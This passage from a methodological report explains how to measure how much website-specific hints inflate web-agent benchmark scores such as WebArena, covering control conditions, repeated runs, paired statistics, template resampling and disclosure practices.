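| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | WebArena | 68.0% | No | None to publish | Yes, the same score |
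| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | OSWorld | 66.3% | Not stated | No | Unclear |
| GBOX, with Claude Code | WebArena | 68.0% | Yes, according to Anthropic | Code public | Unclear |
| Ant Group, OpAgent | WebArena | 71.6% | Yes | Code public | No |
| OPPO, ColorBrowserAgent | WebArena | 71.2% | Yes | Code public | Only on WebArena-Lite (65.4%) and WebChoreArena (34.4%) |
| WebTactix | WebArena | 74.3% | None mentioned | No | Unclear |
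| IBM, CUGA | WebArena | 61.7% | Not stated | Code public | Unclear |
| ASAPP Research, SteP | WebArena | 33.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| University of Illinois and Amazon, AgentOccam with SteP's policies | WebArena | 41.1% | Yes | Yes, by SteP's developers | Yes, 43.1% |

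## How can an evaluation separate the agent from its hints?

A developer can publish every hint it wrote and still leave readers guessing how much the hints added to the score. To find out, someone has to run the same agent again without them, as the researchers behind AgentOccam and WebRetriever did. A full version of this test has six steps:

1. Finish the hints before any scored run, so that the results can't influence them.
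2. Divide the prompt into two files, one for site hints and one for everything else, including answer-format rules. Only the file of site hints changes between runs.
3. Keep the model version, scaffold, copy of the websites, graders and step limit the same.
4. Run the agent in three conditions: with the hints, without them, and with irrelevant text of the same length.
5. Repeat every task in each condition, and reset the site before each attempt.
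6. Compare the results task by task.

Every run includes the format rules, so that the agent doesn't lose points for writing "5 km" just because its hints were removed. A few instructions are partly format rules and partly hints, such as OpenAI's tip that "processing" counts as out for delivery. The tester has to put each of these in either the format file or the hint file and report the choice.

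Some scaffolds give the model a tool for searching stored notes. In the run without hints, the tester should keep the tool but remove the notes, because removing both would mix the effect of the notes with the effect of having the tool.

The step limit can change how much hints improve an agent's score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four levels of information about a scientific task, from nothing extra to a full recipe. Information affected the results more than the time limit or model size did, and extra time helped only agents that had enough information or a capable enough model. A web agent's gain from hints may therefore be different at 30 steps than at 200.

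Hints add text for the model to read, so equal step limits don't make the costs equal. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) argues that tests of web agents should count the cost of using a memory as well as that of extra steps. A tester can report the average cost per task for each condition.

### Why the control needs irrelevant text

Adding hints also makes the prompt longer, which can affect an agent whatever the hints say. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, separated the effect of length from that of content on 56 data-science tasks that models answered in a single reply. One condition added a machine-written skill file for the task, and another added a file about setting up office supplies that had the same format and was within 1% of the same length.

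The models passed 68.3% of the tasks without a file, 67.5% with the skill file and 66.9% with the office-supplies file. Adding a long file therefore lowered the score by 1.4 points and the data-science content raised it by 0.6, which gives the skill file's total effect of −0.8 points. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the same subtraction would work for larger ones.

Huang warns that the office-supplies file may not be harmless, because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. For a web agent, reasonable unrelated instructions would be tips for a site outside the benchmark, such as a library catalogue, clearly labelled as tips for that site.

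Swapping the real hints between sites as a control, so that the agent gets the GitLab tips on the forum, could exaggerate the value of the correct hints. The swapped hints would be false for the forum, and the agent might waste steps looking for a merge request there. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar control, which shuffles the contents of a prompt without changing its layout or length.

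### How many times to repeat each task

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents built from twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings, running each ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores varied even at the setting that should make a model's output most predictable. If a single run with hints scores two points higher than a single run without them, the difference could easily be this kind of noise.

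Wiedmann and colleagues found that they needed about five runs to compare configurations reliably, but web agents may need more or fewer. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), by contrast, the model Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each, completing 42 every time and failing six every time, so only two varied. A pilot on a few dozen tasks would show how consistent an agent is.

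Five attempts at one task shouldn't be counted as five tasks when calculating the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the attempts at each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages. Repeated attempts improve the precision of a comparison with and without hints more than that of a single score, because a task that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In an example with 164 programming problems from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over repeated runs reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

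Repeated runs also let a tester check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A tester can likewise split the runs without hints into two groups and calculate the "uplift" between them. A large value would suggest a fault, such as a website that didn't reset properly.

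### Comparing the runs task by task

Suppose an agent attempts WebArena's 812 tasks once with hints and once without, and its totals match AgentOccam's results with and without SteP's policies.

| | Solved with hints | Failed with hints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without hints | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Failed without hints | 84 | 378 | 462 |
| Total | 334 | 478 | 812 |

The success rate is 43.1% without hints and 41.1% with them, so U is −2.0 points. On 628 tasks, the result was the same both times. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 184. If the hints made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

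z = (100 − 84) / √(100 + 84) ≈ 1.2

Researchers usually want a z of about 2 before they rule out chance. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four, so the example is weak evidence that the hints did harm.

Pairing still lowers the standard error, from 2.5 points for two independent samples to 1.7. The 95% interval for U is then −5.2 to +1.3 points.

The agent could have reached the same totals by solving 10 tasks only with hints and 26 only without. U would still be −2.0 points, but z would be 2.7. Readers can't tell from the two success rates which case occurred, so developers should publish the result of each task.

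McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per task in each condition. When tasks are repeated, the tester can calculate U by taking each task's success rate with hints minus its success rate without them, and averaging these differences. Huang instead took the majority result of three attempts.

### Tasks that share a template

These calculations assume that each task is separate evidence, which isn't true of WebArena because its 812 tasks come from 241 templates. If a tip about leaving an email unsent fixes all the tasks in the email template, those successes amount to one piece of evidence about the tip.

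In the extreme case, where all tasks from a template change together, the test has only about 241 independent observations, and the standard error in the example rises from 1.7 to roughly 3.1 points. The size of the increase varies between real benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error three times as large on one reading test but only 10% larger on another.

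A tester can allow for this by resampling whole templates:

1. Draw 241 templates at random from the 241, allowing repeats, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every task from each template drawn, with its results in both conditions.
3. Calculate U.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval.

No new agent runs are necessary. *WebArena Verified* includes a template number with each task, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can do paired comparisons of grouped results.

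Results for different templates are still somewhat dependent even then, because one tip about the reports menu can affect a dozen templates. Resampling by site would be too crude to be useful with only half a dozen applications. The interval therefore applies to new kinds of task on the same sites, not to new sites.

### The overfitting gap

The uplift may also be smaller on tasks that the hint writer hasn't seen. Success rates with hints reveal this overfitting gap only if the two sets of tasks are equally difficult. If they aren't, the tester has to compare uplifts:

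G = U on tasks the writer saw − U on held-out tasks

Suppose hints raise the success rate from 50% to 62% on tasks the writer saw, and from 38% to 43% on held-out tasks. U is 12 points on the first set and 5 on the second, so G is 7 points. The success rates with hints differ by 19 points, but 12 of those points are because the held-out tasks are harder even without hints.

Someone who wants to know what the hints will do for new tasks should use the 5 points and ignore the 12.

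The gap is harder to measure than the uplift because it combines the errors of two estimates. If each set has 406 tasks and the runs disagree as often as in the McNemar example, G has a standard error of about 3.3 points, before allowing for templates. With one run per condition, a gap of 7 points would be barely distinguishable from zero.

It is best to divide the tasks at random before anyone writes a hint, because otherwise G can reflect differences between the tasks. For example, ColorBrowserAgent's tips raised scores more on WebChoreArena's unseen tasks than on WebArena-Lite, which would make G −5.8 points. This is probably because WebChoreArena's tasks are harder, leaving more failures for the tips to fix.

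What the tester holds out determines which claim the result supports.

| Held out from the writer | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from familiar templates | The writer saw one request to fork a project, and the test has another | The hints work when only the details change |
| Whole templates | The writer saw nothing about merge requests | The hints help with new kinds of task on the same site |
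| Whole sites | The writer saw GitLab but not the forum | The agent can handle a site for which nobody wrote hints |

On a held-out site, U should be close to zero, because a website-specific hint is by definition useless on other sites. If U stays well above zero, some of the hints are general advice. The success rate on the held-out site still measures the agent on its own. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses this kind of split, training web agents on 52 sites and testing them on 165 tasks from 13 others.

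A company might instead claim that it can quickly prepare its agent for any site. To test that, an evaluator could give the company's hint writers one day to work on a new site, then test the agent on tasks the writers haven't seen.

### What benchmark makers can change

Benchmark makers can make some hints unnecessary by putting the conventions in the task. *WebArena Verified* does this throughout, so an agent asked for monthly order counts can write "Jan" or "January" without a special rule. The agent also has to state what type of task it performed. The new grader can therefore fail an agent that opens the right page but never retrieves the numbers, whereas the original grader could pass it.

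The software records a version number for each task and a checksum for the task set and the grader. A checksum is a short code that changes if the file changes, so readers can confirm that the runs with and without hints used the same test. The grader uses the agent's answer and a recording of the browser's network traffic, so a tester can regrade old runs without restarting the websites.

Testers still need to state exactly which tasks they used. The benchmark's abstract describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, a page of the current documentation, lists 258. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of the full benchmark's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia files wouldn't download.

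Some of the graders also accept only one way of completing a task. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), an agent called Baya can create a forum post without sending the browser request that the grader checks for, so the grader wouldn't count the post as a success. A hint that sends an agent to a private API could similarly lower the agent's score even if it completes the task.

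WebArena Verified's introductory guide has no rule about site hints. The task file that the benchmark exports for agents includes the site's name and the template number, and a scaffold could use either to load a matching hint. Clearer tasks are also less realistic, since real users are often vague. *WebChoreArena* accepts that agents need to handle ambiguous instructions. But an agent can ask a real user what they meant, which it can't do with a grader.

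Benchmark makers have several other options:

- They can give every agent the same official manual. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, already provides a written policy for each type of business. A shared manual makes access to information equal.
- They can keep some sites private, so that nobody can write hints for them in advance. The benchmark's staff would then have to run the agents themselves and watch for leaks.
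- They can vary the interface. *TimeWarp* (2026) offers several versions of its sites, so a tester could write hints for one version and measure U on the others. Menu paths would probably suffer more than vocabulary tips. Kara, in *WAREX*, simulates common website failures on existing benchmarks, including WebArena, which could show whether hints still help when a page doesn't work as they describe.
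- They can list scores with and without hints in separate columns, which the public WebArena leaderboards don't do. An empty column would at least show that a developer hadn't reported the other score.

### A checklist that leaves out hints

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader standard, a 43-item checklist in three parts. The parts cover whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether the grader recognises success, and whether the benchmark's makers report its limits.

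They applied it to ten benchmarks and found reporting problems in all of them. WebArena met 6 of the 13 reporting items. An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, because the language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A".

None of the 43 items in Zhu and colleagues' checklist mentions hints, although several are relevant. According to these items, benchmark makers should specify the answer format in the task, keep a private test set, avoid live websites and state whether they are evaluating a model or a whole agent framework. Zhu and colleagues classify WebArena as a test of models, but its leaderboard scores are for whole systems, including any hints. A benchmark could satisfy every item and still rank agents with hints against agents without them.

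Another item is to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. A useful similar baseline for hints would be a model that receives the task and the hints but can't open the website. If it passes a task that it fails without the hints, the hints probably gave away the answer. This test should catch SteP's instruction to answer "N/A" when asked to change a delivery address.

### Costs and objections

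The full design is expensive. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites costs that can exceed a dollar per task when a large model handles every step. Three conditions with five attempts at each of 812 tasks make 12,180 attempts, which would cost more than $12,000 at a dollar each.

The 258-task Hard subset would reduce this to 3,870 attempts. But if the runs disagreed as often as in the McNemar example, the standard error for one run per condition would rise from 1.7 to about 3.0 points, and an uplift of less than 6 points could go unnoticed. Hints may also help more or less on these harder tasks than on the full benchmark. A developer with little money should probably keep all the tasks and start with two runs in each of the two main conditions, then add the irrelevant-text control on a random sample.

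If removing the hints would leave an agent with few instructions, as removing SteP's policies would, the tester can replace them with a sensible general prompt and publish that prompt too. Some developers will object that their agent was never meant to work without hints. The score may understate what they could have achieved by designing an agent without them, but it still shows how much this agent depends on its hints.

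Companies may also consider their hints trade secrets, especially if the same text is part of a product. They can still publish the uplift, which reveals almost nothing about the wording, and let an outside evaluator read the hints in confidence. If they publish the text, future models may learn it in training and use it even in the run "without hints".

Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's measured success on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. If a site changes between the run with hints and the run without them, the resulting difference in scores looks like an effect of the hints. Testers can reduce this risk by running each task with and without hints close together in time and in random order. *PersonaTrail* (2026) checks its tasks before each round of testing and drops those that no longer work.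 Neither step restores an old version of a site, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the test later.

### What developers should disclose

Even a developer that can't afford the full test can describe its hints at little cost. *Surfer 2*, for instance, reports that its WebArena agent had "lightweight, category-specific initialization prompts" loosely inspired by OpenAI's. That tells readers that the agent had extra help, but they also need to know who wrote the prompts and which tasks the writers had seen. A useful disclosure would have six entries:

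- The full text of the hints. If it is secret, the developer can give its length, the kinds of tip it contains and a checksum. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) fixes its skill files this way, so that any later change is detectable.
- The author, whether a person or a model, and any sources used, such as the site's manual or records of failed attempts.
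- The tasks, templates and results that the author saw while writing, including those from earlier rounds of debugging.
- The date when the author finished the hints, and the version of each site that they describe.
- How the hints reach the agent: in the opening prompt, by matching the page's address, or through a search tool.
- The scores with and without the hints, with the number of runs and the result of each task. If there was no run without hints, the developer should say so.
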